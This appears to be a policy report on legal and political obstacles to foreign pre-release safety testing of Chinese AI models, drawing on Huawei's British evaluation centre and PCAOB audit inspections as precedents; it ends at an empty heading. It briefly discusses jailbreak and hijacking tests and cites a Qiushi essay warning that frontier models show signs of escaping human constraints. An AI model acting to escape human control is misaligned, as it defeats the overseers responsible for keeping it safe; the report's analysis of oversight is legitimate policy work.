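Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored in the mainland to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without the approval of the Chinese authorities. This rule applies to any amount of data on any subject. A company that violates it can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and regulators can suspend the company's business.

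The law doesn't define "law enforcement institution". CAISI and the British institute don't look like law enforcement institutions, since they can't fine anyone or block a release. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, lists Article 36 under blocking statutes, which restrict companies from complying with foreign legal demands. A company that volunteers for a test isn't responding to such a demand.

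However, the article prohibits providing the data even if the company does so voluntarily. Chinese officials might also ask who else would see the results. CAISI's parent department enforces American export controls, and evaluators from other agencies can join its tests. The European Commission would be an even riskier recipient because it can fine developers under the EU's AI Act. A university or private evaluator would be the safest choice, provided it didn't pass the data on to a government.

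Logs and training records are clearly data stored in the mainland, but a model's new answer to a tester's prompt arguably isn't, because it didn't exist until the tester asked for it. The developer could strengthen its position with a contract that forbids the institute from passing anything to police, prosecutors or export control officials, if the law governing the institute allows that promise.

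Moving the company's headquarters abroad wouldn't avoid Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which covers multinational companies with operations in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021).

Beijing could also permit a test under Article 36, which requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties or "the principle of equality and reciprocity". An agreement between governments would fit that wording better than an application from one developer, particularly if the foreign government offered comparable access in return. No developer is publicly known to have asked for approval under the article for an AI test.

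### Undisclosed software flaws

China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities affect only hacking tests, which foreign governments want more than almost any other kind. The rules bar people and organizations that look for software flaws from giving undisclosed ones to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. A researcher in China who finds a new flaw in Chrome can therefore tell Google but not CAISI. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues) still lists the rules as current Chinese law.

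Many hacking tests don't involve new flaws. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, or ask it to exploit flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. The vulnerability rules don't restrict the results of these tests.

The rules restrict what a developer can send abroad when its model finds a new software flaw, as MiniMax's M4 did during development. MiniMax couldn't safely send the British institute the details while the flaw was still secret. It could report the flaw to the software's maker, wait for a fix and a public notice, and then discuss it with the institute. This can take months, so the evidence might arrive long after the model's release. MiniMax could probably share the number of flaws and their severity earlier, as long as this didn't help anyone locate them.

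The rules are less clear when a tester in London uses the API to find a new software flaw. The developer could argue that the tester made the discovery and the developer only supplied a tool. But the details would have come from the developer's servers in China, and the argument would be weak if both sides had set up the test to look for new flaws. They could avoid the question by having the model search software written for the test.

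Western governments have their own reason to avoid looking for new flaws on a Chinese company's servers. Software makers must report flaws in their own products to China's industry ministry within two days. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, say the rules only encourage reporting flaws in other companies' products. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the duty as also covering products that a company uses. They cite the case of Alibaba Cloud, which failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source software package. Regulators punished the company by suspending a partnership with it.

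Cary and Del Rosso also found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national cyber emergency center, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. If CAISI used a Chinese API to find a new flaw in Windows, the details would be in the developer's logs, and Chinese intelligence might get them before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

The two-day reporting duty limits how confidential a test can be, even when the test covers only the developer's own product. If a foreign tester found a flaw in the software behind Z.ai's API, Z.ai would have to tell the ministry, even if it had promised the tester confidentiality. The rules predate ChatGPT, and it isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under them.

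### Which tests the rules would slow down

An ordinary API test of a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry, its resistance to jailbreaks or its skill with known software flaws would probably not need a data export procedure. Testing the model with reduced safeguards makes little difference, because the rules depend on what the answers contain. The main legal doubt concerns Article 36, and it is smaller if the tester has no enforcement powers.

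Delays are more likely when testers ask for logs, large training samples or internal technical documents. A government can't get these by downloading the weights after release, so the rules are most likely to delay the most informative part of early access. Tests that search for flaws in real software are the hardest to arrange, because the developer couldn't safely share the details of any new flaws until they were public.

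Officials could stop even a harmless API test without stretching any of these rules. Article 24 of the Data Security Law provides for a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, and the result is final.

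## How Beijing speaks of foreign access to its models

Whether officials would use that power against a foreign test depends on how they see such tests, and they have said almost nothing about this in public. No Chinese ministry appears to have called foreign pre-release testing a security risk or welcomed it. The ministries have said a good deal about related matters, mainly American accusations of copying and China's terms for cooperating on AI. Beijing's view of testing can only be inferred from those statements and a few reported measures.

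### Silence on testing itself

China's ministries also seem to have ignored CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. There have now been at least six, including one NIST lists for GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August. But ministry spokespeople take questions almost every working day, so one may have made a remark that went unnoticed abroad.

Kimi K3 gave Chinese officials an obvious occasion to discuss foreign testing. On July 23, the day the American and British institutes published their test results, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered a question about the model's developer, Moonshot, according to Phoenix TV. But the question was whether Moonshot had copied American technology, and Lin probably answered before the results came out.

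Officials have been just as quiet about cooperation on testing. In September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm that China had agreed to a formal AI channel with Washington, including a hotline for safety incidents. TMTPost reported that Guo Jiakun, another spokesman, pointed to earlier announcements on the trade talks and suggested asking the departments responsible. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and recalled the two presidents' agreement to build relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". He does not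 mention testing in the account given in 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

Beijing loses little by staying silent about foreign testing of its models. CAISI can test published weights without permission, and an official who objected would be criticizing foreigners for downloading Chinese models, which China encourages them to do. If no foreign government has asked to test an unreleased model, Chinese ministries have not had to decide how to respond.

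### The argument over copying

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to Washington citing national security to justify acting against Chinese technology companies. In March 2025, after reports that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed stretching the concept of national security too far (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

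The dispute got much worse on July 22, 2026. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Within hours, Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies.

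MOFCOM replied to the U.S. sanctions threats on July 27, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* is a full translation of the reply. The ministry's spokesperson argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be copies, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Nearly 200 American startups had also asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The spokesperson called the threats "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" and promised to take all necessary measures to defend China's interests, but ended by asking for more dialogue on AI.

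In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of unauthorized distillation. Mao told reporters that she hadn't read the report and that the two countries should cooperate more, according to Yicai. Xinhua's record of her answer omits her remark that she hadn't read the report.

MOFCOM's response the same day was longer and angrier. The ministry accused Washington of tying the interests of certain companies to national security and of using "coercive state agencies to interfere in normal commercial activities", as translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but also offered "constructive and professional" discussions based on equality and mutual benefit.

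MOFCOM's September statement is probably the best official guide to how the ministry would react to an American test, though neither of its statements concerns testing. The NSA sets the classified benchmark in the newer American testing scheme, so a Chinese developer that joined would show its model to one of the agencies MOFCOM complained about. CAISI is a civilian body, but it belongs to the department that runs the Entity List. The complaint would apply much less to a test by a foreign university.

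### Terms, penalties and travel

When MOFCOM published the draft export list in October, its spokesperson said that China favored working with other countries on the basis of "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit" to deal with the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. The implications for testing are uncertain. "Equality" seems to favor reciprocity, as does similar wording in the CAC's 2023 Measures, but Chinese ministries use these words about almost every kind of foreign cooperation. The two risks MOFCOM named are more interesting, because a safety test could help measure them.

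The evidence for a new security offense is weaker. Reuters reported in July that officials and companies discussing limits on foreign access had also considered making it a national security offense to leak or steal advanced AI technology, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI startups. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), a newsletter that relayed the story, got one company's name wrong. Nothing in the October announcement creates such an offense, though one wouldn't expect to find it in an export catalogue.

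A test that the developer agreed to wouldn't be theft, and officials could hardly call it a leak if they had approved it. But an engineer who told visiting testers more than the agreement allowed might be prosecuted, so a company would have trouble finding employees willing to host the testers.

In *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), Trivium China interpreted the July talks as Beijing's attempt to gain a power it lacks. It noted that regulators had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release or deciding who could use it, while Washington was already controlling access to models such as Mythos. On this reading, Beijing wants to choose who gets access, and those it chooses could include a foreign tester.

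Reports of travel limits also rest on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. This was advice, not a formal ban, according to the newspaper, and officials may have changed it since. But the advice is more relevant to testing than most of the official statements are, because a thorough test requires the developer's engineers to explain their model to foreigners, the kind of conversation the advice was meant to prevent.

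### What a tester would see

Chinese officials and commentators give or imply four reasons to be wary of foreign access. Foreigners might steal the methods behind a model, find its weaknesses, use what they find to justify sanctions, or turn the model's hacking ability against China. The table shows estimates of how far each level of access would justify each worry.

| What the tester gets | Stolen methods | Exposed weaknesses | Grounds for sanctions | Use in hacking |
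|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Answers that could help train a rival | Jailbreaks, hijacking, political bias | Bad scores, hints of copying | Little more than customers get |
| API access with reduced safeguards | The same, plus answers that customers can't get | Full ability in hacking and weapons | Evidence of dangerous abilities | Working attack code, but the developer can log each request |
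| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Training methods and unedited reasoning, if shown | Causes of failures | Possible proof of copying | Limited by supervision |
| Custody of the weights | The model's design, but not its training data | Everything the tester has time to find | Much the same as with reduced safeguards | A hacking tool beyond China's control |

Fear of losing methods comes up often in Chinese discussion of technology exports. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times in October that certain countries were imposing "direct or indirect forced technology transfer" on China, and that updating the export catalogue would help stop them from "cherry-picking" its best technology. Cui was defending the whole catalogue, including solar panels. After Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3 and sharing the revenue with Z.ai, a commentator writing as 鸿辰 (2026)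 applied the idea to AI models. *中国大模型出海，该高兴更该警惕* warned that American companies would learn how Chinese models are designed and behave, then build substitutes. This is one columnist's opinion, and anyone can learn the same things from published weights.

MOFCOM would have trouble raising this worry about an API test, because in September it defended distillation as a common practice and a "neutral technical method". The worry is a much better argument against visits to the developer's premises.

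CAISI's reports explain much of the worry about weaknesses. In the first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST presented security shortcomings and censorship as possible risks to American national security. NIST called its measure of Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers a "CCP alignment score". An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that these testers aren't neutral. But CAISI found all of this in models that anyone could download, so refusing early access wouldn't have kept any of it private.

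Weaknesses that testers keep to themselves are a more serious problem. If an American agency found a reliable way to hijack a new model and kept it secret, it could later use the method against Chinese ministries or power companies that had adopted the model. It would need only ordinary API access to find one. The developer could protect itself somewhat by searching its logs for successful attacks, but it couldn't do this if the tester held the weights.

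Chinese media write more about sanctions than about any of the other worries. 科技日报's *美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, described a familiar American routine of alleging intellectual property theft and then imposing sanctions. The magazine 文化纵横 published a translation of a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment, covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking, within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The magazine's editors made a similar point about this kind of security research, writing that the supposed threats would be used to lobby for suppressing China. The editors don't speak for the government, but the proposed assessments closely resemble what CAISI already does.

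American politicians have given them some support. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The committee wants to penalize "illicit extraction" from American models, though, not poor test results. It also found that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A developer might therefore fail to win over Congress with a good test result.

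Evidence of copying is thus the most dangerous thing a tester could take away, and it is more likely to be in the training records than in the model's answers. An API test might turn up hints, such as answers in which the model is called Claude, but these prove little because such text is common online. Records inspected on the developer's premises could show whether copying took place. A developer confident that its records would clear it might want a foreign tester to see them.

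The fear of hacking is more about American models than about testers. Trivium China suggested that if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China, or to attack other countries, which would then blame China. This is a good argument for caution about open weights but a weak one against government testers, because the American government can already use stronger American models. A Chinese model several months behind would add little to what the government's hackers can do.

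At the API level, then, Beijing's main reason for caution is what Washington might do with the results.

### The case for openness

China's leaders also argue for openness. In his July speech, President Xi Jinping called for AI to be both open and controllable, and announced WAICO. He promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", as quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). He also called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure.

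When Xi speaks of openness, he mostly means letting poorer countries use Chinese models. That doesn't obviously extend to letting foreign officials inspect a model before launch. His call for monitoring implies that somebody should examine powerful models, but Chinese regulators could do that alone.

An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, discussed the dangers much more directly in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Officials read Qiushi for clues to what the leadership thinks, so the essay makes it politically safer for anyone in the system to propose joint safety work. It could also support the opposite policy, because someone who believes a model might escape human control has a good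 reason to keep it inside the country and show it to as few people as possible.

The foreign ministry had sounded very different two months earlier. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development and common safety standards, it rejected the idea of slowing down and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha, a Chinese news site relaying an Axios story. The ministry may only have been responding to American companies it suspected of trying to hold China back. Either way, Chinese institutions don't yet describe the danger in the same terms, and some would be more receptive than others to a foreign government's proposal for testing.

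Its best allies would be the scholars around CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues judged that these scholars were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and wanted common international standards to reduce them. Some have gone further, including Andrew Yao, who joined Western scientists in Venice in September 2024 to call for research into how states could verify safety claims made by developers and other states. Such research could eventually make access less of an issue, because a developer might be able to prove, without handing over the model, that it had run a test properly.

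These scholars' influence is uncertain. Singer and colleagues thought that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and that by mid-2025 the association had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations in China. In its October statement, MOFCOM expressed concern about loss of control, which suggests that the scholars' ideas have spread since then, though Mythos may have contributed more to this than any scholar did.

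State media also welcome some foreign evaluations. To rebut the charge of copying, a commentary in 科技日报 cited the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who had noted that Kimi K3 ranked second on one Western index, third on another and first on a test of web programming. The commentary also contrasted K3's openness with American models that it called a technical "black box". The rankings were flattering and came from private organizations, which probably explains the warm reception. A foreign institute that found a Chinese model safe might be just as welcome, but it couldn't promise that result in advance.

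### The United Nations, WAICO and a multilateral tester

Singer and colleagues write that China has traditionally preferred to discuss AI at the United Nations, though they saw CnAISDA as a sign that it was willing to talk elsewhere too. The UN suits China because developing countries have a large majority there, many of them want cheap access to AI more than they want restrictions on it, and Washington can't write the rules alone. MOFCOM was addressing the same countries in September when it complained that the United States wants to be the only winner in AI.

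China has its own organization for this purpose, WAICO, which launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Chatham House counts all of them, including Russia, as part of the Global South. Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and Pakistan are also members. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing wants to expand the membership greatly, mostly by adding more countries from the Global South. China has also promised about 5,000 training places through regional bodies such as the African Union. Nothing suggests that WAICO employs people who could test a frontier model, or that any member has offered it an unreleased one.

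Beijing would probably view a multilateral tester more favorably than an American one, because MOFCOM's complaints about security agencies and American hegemony wouldn't apply and no single government could decide how to present the results. As a precedent, China admits inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to industrial sites, under a treaty that also subjects the United States to inspection.

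Having an international organization run the tests instead of the United States would do less to ease the technical worries. A tester from Brazil or Malaysia who studied a developer's training methods could pass them on as easily as an American could, and an organization with more member states has more people who might leak. If the United States were a member, it would also expect to see the results. Beijing could reduce these risks by limiting testers to API access and having them report only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. That might satisfy a government that wanted reassurance, but a government that wanted to know how capable the model was would need more information.

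Beijing would be most comfortable with WAICO, since MOFCOM has already promised to make exports between WAICO members easier. But no Western government was among WAICO's founders, and Washington would be unlikely to trust a safety finding from an organization that China created. A UN body could include both countries, and each might judge its findings more fairly. It would first need staff who can test frontier models. It would also need American developers willing to submit their models, because China would have little reason to accept inspections that the United States had refused.

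## Two earlier cases of foreign inspection: Huawei in Britain and Chinese audit firms

Chinese companies have accepted Western inspections at least twice without China getting comparable inspections in return. From 2010, the telecoms company Huawei let people vetted by British intelligence read its source code. American regulators began inspecting Chinese accounting firms in 2022, after Beijing had kept them out for most of two decades. Both arrangements protected access to a Western market, but market access is a weaker incentive for an AI developer that gives its model weights away.

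### Huawei's evaluation center in Britain

Huawei entered Britain's phone networks by winning a contract from BT, the country's largest telecoms company, in 2005. The British government worried that Beijing might use the equipment to spy or to shut networks down. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010. The centre's engineers looked for security flaws in products that British phone companies used or had ordered.

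Huawei owned the center, employed the staff and paid for everything, but the British government controlled who worked there. Everyone needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its own intelligence officers. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could use the vetting process to veto anyone. New recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for clearance.

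Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee thought this left Huawei "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to take over, according to ISPreview's *UK intelligence committee raises security concerns over BT's Chinese kit* (2013). Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for non-employees. He also feared that taxpayers might be liable for losses if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers.

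He recommended closer supervision instead. GCHQ was to lead the selection of the center's senior managers, and an oversight board began work in 2014. The board's chair ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive, but GCHQ made the final decision in any disagreement. Every year, vetted accountants from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and in the audit for 2018 they found no major problem.

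MOFCOM now objects to American security agencies interfering in business. Huawei accepted supervision by a foreign intelligence agency for a decade.

### What the center found

By the end of 2018 the center had 38 staff, and Huawei had approved the center's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code. The center evaluated 39 products that year, up from 27 in 2017, and reported several hundred flaws and other problems to British phone companies.

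The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* described the worst problems. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later release, which was supposed to reflect Huawei's improvements, had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Elsewhere in the code, unsafe functions had the names of safe ones, and the board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

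The center also couldn't confirm that the code it read was the code running in British networks. To check this, engineers build the program from the source code themselves and compare it with the one Huawei ships. Huawei supplied four products for such a test, but its build process was so disorganized that the center couldn't run the test on a useful scale. AI testers who access a model through an API have a similar problem, because the developer could later release a different model. If the model is released with open weights, testers who have held the weights themselves can easily check that they match by comparing the files' digital fingerprints.

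British officials also inspected Huawei in China. The board met at the company's Shanghai site in June 2018, and the NCSC used an extra day to examine how Huawei kept track of the software components in its products. It chose OpenSSL as an example. Queries on the live development database showed that Huawei allowed an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. This was supervised work on the developer's premises, the third of the four levels of access to an AI model. It was a good test because Huawei had no say in which component the officials chose.

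The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security could be managed in the long term. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan. The NCSC didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The center was unable to match the code to the products, so the board couldn't have confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors, although Huawei (2019) announced that it had.

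### Huawei's removal from 5G, and what it had gained

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G networks. In July it reversed that decision and banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020. It also told phone companies to remove the Huawei 5G equipment they already had by the end of 2027.

The immediate cause was Washington's decision in May 2020 to restrict Huawei's supply of chips made with American technology, not the center's findings, which had been public for more than a year. Huawei's future products would have to use other chips, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for them. Pressure from Washington and from members of the governing party probably mattered too. The center kept working because the old equipment was still in use, and the board published its seventh annual report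 in 2021.

By the time of the ban, Huawei had been selling equipment to British phone companies for about 15 years, and the center had existed for nearly ten. The market mattered enough for Huawei to promise in 2013 to spend £1.3 billion on investment and goods in Britain, a target it was on track to meet in 2015, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2016). Huawei could also cite British scrutiny to customers elsewhere, and the center's skilled engineers found flaws that the company's own staff had missed.

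Beijing's reasons for tolerating the center have to be inferred. Huawei was one of China's most successful exporters, with equipment in 140 countries by 2013, and it might have lost one of its most important Western markets if Beijing had refused. The arrangement also required little of the Chinese government. Huawei employees read the code in a Huawei building, so the code legally never left the company, even though it had left China.

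Beijing might be more wary of such a center today. GCHQ learned of undisclosed flaws in equipment that many countries used, presumably including China, and it could have exploited them. China's Data Security Law and its rules on software flaws date from 2021, long after the center opened. But MOFCOM's draft export list would allow automatic licenses for companies that run their own computing centers abroad. A Chinese AI developer that owned a testing center in Britain might qualify more easily than one that lent its model weights to a British institute.

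### Why American inspectors couldn't see Chinese audits

Every company listed on an American stock exchange needs an outside auditor to check its accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor examined and concluded. Most countries with such auditors agreed to these inspections, but China didn't.

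China's first objection was secrecy. Working papers can include contracts, customer data and correspondence with government offices, and in 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited foreign access to them on national security grounds. The second objection was sovereignty. A revised securities law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and forbids companies to send securities documents abroad without official permission. Earlier attempts at compromise had failed. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB decided it wasn't getting enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

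In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred companies from trading on American markets if Chinese authorities blocked inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its work. It calculated that the affected audit firms had signed reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

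Delisting would have hurt Chinese companies because they had few equally good places to raise money. American stock markets in 2022 were 2.6 times as large as those of mainland China and Hong Kong combined, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service judged that the law had probably pushed Beijing into an agreement.

### The 2022 agreement and the Hong Kong inspections

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed the agreement on August 26, 2022, and didn't publish it. The two sides described it differently. The Americans said they could choose any audit, read every page, interview anyone involved and take away what they needed. The CSRC stressed that cooperation was mutual and that the two sides would plan inspections together. Beijing Review's *Fact Check* said American inspectors would get audit papers through the Chinese side.

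The two governments also described the interviews differently. American officials said that PCAOB investigators would question witnesses directly, while the CSRC said that Chinese officials would "take part in and assist in" the interviews, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight of registered accounting*. Both statements could be true of the same interview. The agreement may have been possible partly because each government could describe it to its own public as a success.

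The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The inspectors first chose five audits, then added three after learning more from the firms. They deliberately picked from the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. To see whether documents would leave Chinese control, they asked for one batch halfway through the visit and another at the end, and both arrived on time.

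On December 15 the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access for the first time. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that the Chinese authorities had withheld and redacted nothing. In a PCAOB statement that day, its chair, Erica Williams, said the access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". Two weeks later Congress increased that leverage by shortening the period before delisting from three years to two.

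"Complete access" meant access to everything in the auditors' files, not to everything about the companies. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could still examine their past audits, but not future ones. Companies could also withhold state secrets from their auditors. An AI developer could similarly remove a model's most sensitive abilities before a foreign test, as MiniMax did with M4 before its public launch.

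### Confidentiality rules and inspections since 2023

China rewrote its confidentiality rules to fit the agreement. The 2009 rules had required either that Chinese regulators lead inspections in China or that foreign regulators rely on the Chinese regulators' findings. The CSRC proposed dropping that requirement in April 2022, during the talks. The new rules took effect on March 31, 2023, and allow foreign inspections through cooperation between regulators.

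The 2023 rules still require a company to get official approval before it gives its auditor documents that contain state secrets. Working papers produced in mainland China must stay there unless the authorities approve their transfer. So Beijing kept the legal power to stop any document from leaving but agreed to use it less. It could do the same for AI testing, since officials can remove most of the obstacles in its export and data rules by granting approval.

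The PCAOB's first reports, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits it inspected. That November, the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because staff had cheated on training tests. In March 2024 it penalized three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm. Beijing let the inspections continue even though they embarrassed large accounting firms, perhaps because few of the findings reflected badly on the government.

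The agreement has now lasted four years. In October 2026 the PCAOB's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the agency, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance. Inspection work had moved from Hong Kong to the mainland, which suggests that Beijing had grown more comfortable with it. But Washington was examining the agreement more closely again, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026), and the threat of delisting remains in law.

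### The two cases compared

| | Huawei in Britain | Chinese audit firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | Sales to British phone companies | American listings of about 200 companies |
| Who saw what | Huawei staff with British clearance saw source code; officials saw their findings and some live systems | American inspectors saw complete working papers, some of them on a view-only basis |
| Place of work | Banbury, with official visits to Shenzhen and Shanghai | Hong Kong in 2022, Shanghai by 2026 |
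| Control over removal | Huawei held the code, and board members needed its written consent to disclose its information, with some exceptions | Chinese regulators handed over the documents |
| Given in return | Access to the British market and help with finding flaws | Continued listing, and a formal promise of mutual assistance |

The audit case is the better guide to who would have to agree to foreign testing of AI models. Huawei could accept British terms largely on its own, but the accounting firms couldn't open their files without breaking Chinese law, however much they wanted to keep their clients. The American threat worked because it also affected companies that Beijing cared about. A Chinese AI developer is in much the same position as the accounting firms, so a foreign government would have to persuade Beijing as well as the company.

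The arrangements for transferring material are the easiest part to copy. A Chinese regulator could pass a developer's records to foreign testers, as the CSRC did with audit papers. Beijing would see everything transferred, and the testers could still insist on complete files. The most sensitive records could be view-only. This would work better for training methods than for weights, because testers need to run a model.

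The inspections weren't really reciprocal in either case. Britain didn't offer Chinese officials the source code of British products. Under the audit agreement, each side promises to assist the other, but China doesn't seem to have used it to inspect American auditors. China received commercial benefits instead, and Beijing apparently thought they were enough.

### Where an AI model is different

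Stolen source code for a base station would help a rival, but the rival would still have to design hardware, obtain chips and build the product. Audit papers can reveal a company's secrets, but they don't give a rival the ability to do the company's work. Someone with a complete copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can use the model the same day. The two earlier cases are therefore little evidence of whether China would let a foreign government hold unreleased weights. They are more relevant to testing through an API or on the developer's premises, and to models whose weights the developer is about to publish anyway.

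An AI model may also have military uses. British officials feared what China might do through Huawei's equipment, and inspection could only reduce that danger. Inspecting a model like the unrestricted version of M4 would create a danger for China by exposing the model's hacking ability. Beijing accepted foreign inspectors when the secrets belonged mostly to companies, but it might decide differently about an ability that its own armed forces wanted.

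Inspectors of AI models would also have less time. The British center aimed to examine each relevant product every two years. Huawei had 30 days to deliver source code and sometimes missed that deadline. An AI developer may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, so a center like the one in Banbury would need a standing agreement and staff who already had clearance.

Many Chinese AI developers also depend less on Western approval than Huawei did. Huawei's British customers were a handful of phone companies that the government could instruct. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a developer with a large Chinese business can do without British government customers. Some developers do rely on foreign customers, though. MiniMax was earning more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

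### Whether any Western threat is as strong as delisting

Delisting would now affect only some Chinese AI companies. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in the US, but their shares also trade in Hong Kong. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong. Congress would also need to pass a new law to delist companies that refuse model testing, because the 2020 act covers only audits.

The Entity List has proved less harmful than it looks. The United States added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but the company still released GLM-5.2 a year and a half later. The list did far more harm to Huawei, which depended on foreign factories for advanced chips.

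Chips are probably Washington's strongest source of leverage, since Chinese developers are short of the best ones. The United States could make sales conditional on testing. But it restricts chips mainly to slow China's progress in AI, and it would have to relax that policy to reward a company that cooperated. Beijing also wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips, so it might turn down the offer.

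The European Union has the clearest legal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it. It can also order the model's withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could matter to a company with many European customers, but they apply to models already on the market, and withdrawing a model doesn't remove copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. Britain has a smaller market and no comparable law.

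A threat also works better when the other side knows how to avoid the penalty. The 2020 act set a deadline, the PCAOB published three tests for complete access, and it lifted its finding less than four months after signing the agreement. The sanctions Bessent threatened in July 2026 were punishment for alleged copying, and a developer had no reason to think that admitting testers would prevent them.

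Congress could pass a law closer to the audit law, barring American cloud companies from selling models whose developers refused testing before release. Z.ai would lose its share of revenue from Amazon's sales of GLM-5.3. But the nearly 200 American startups that asked to keep access to Chinese open models would probably object. They could also still run downloaded copies on their own machines unless Congress banned that too.

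## Whether one-sided access could last

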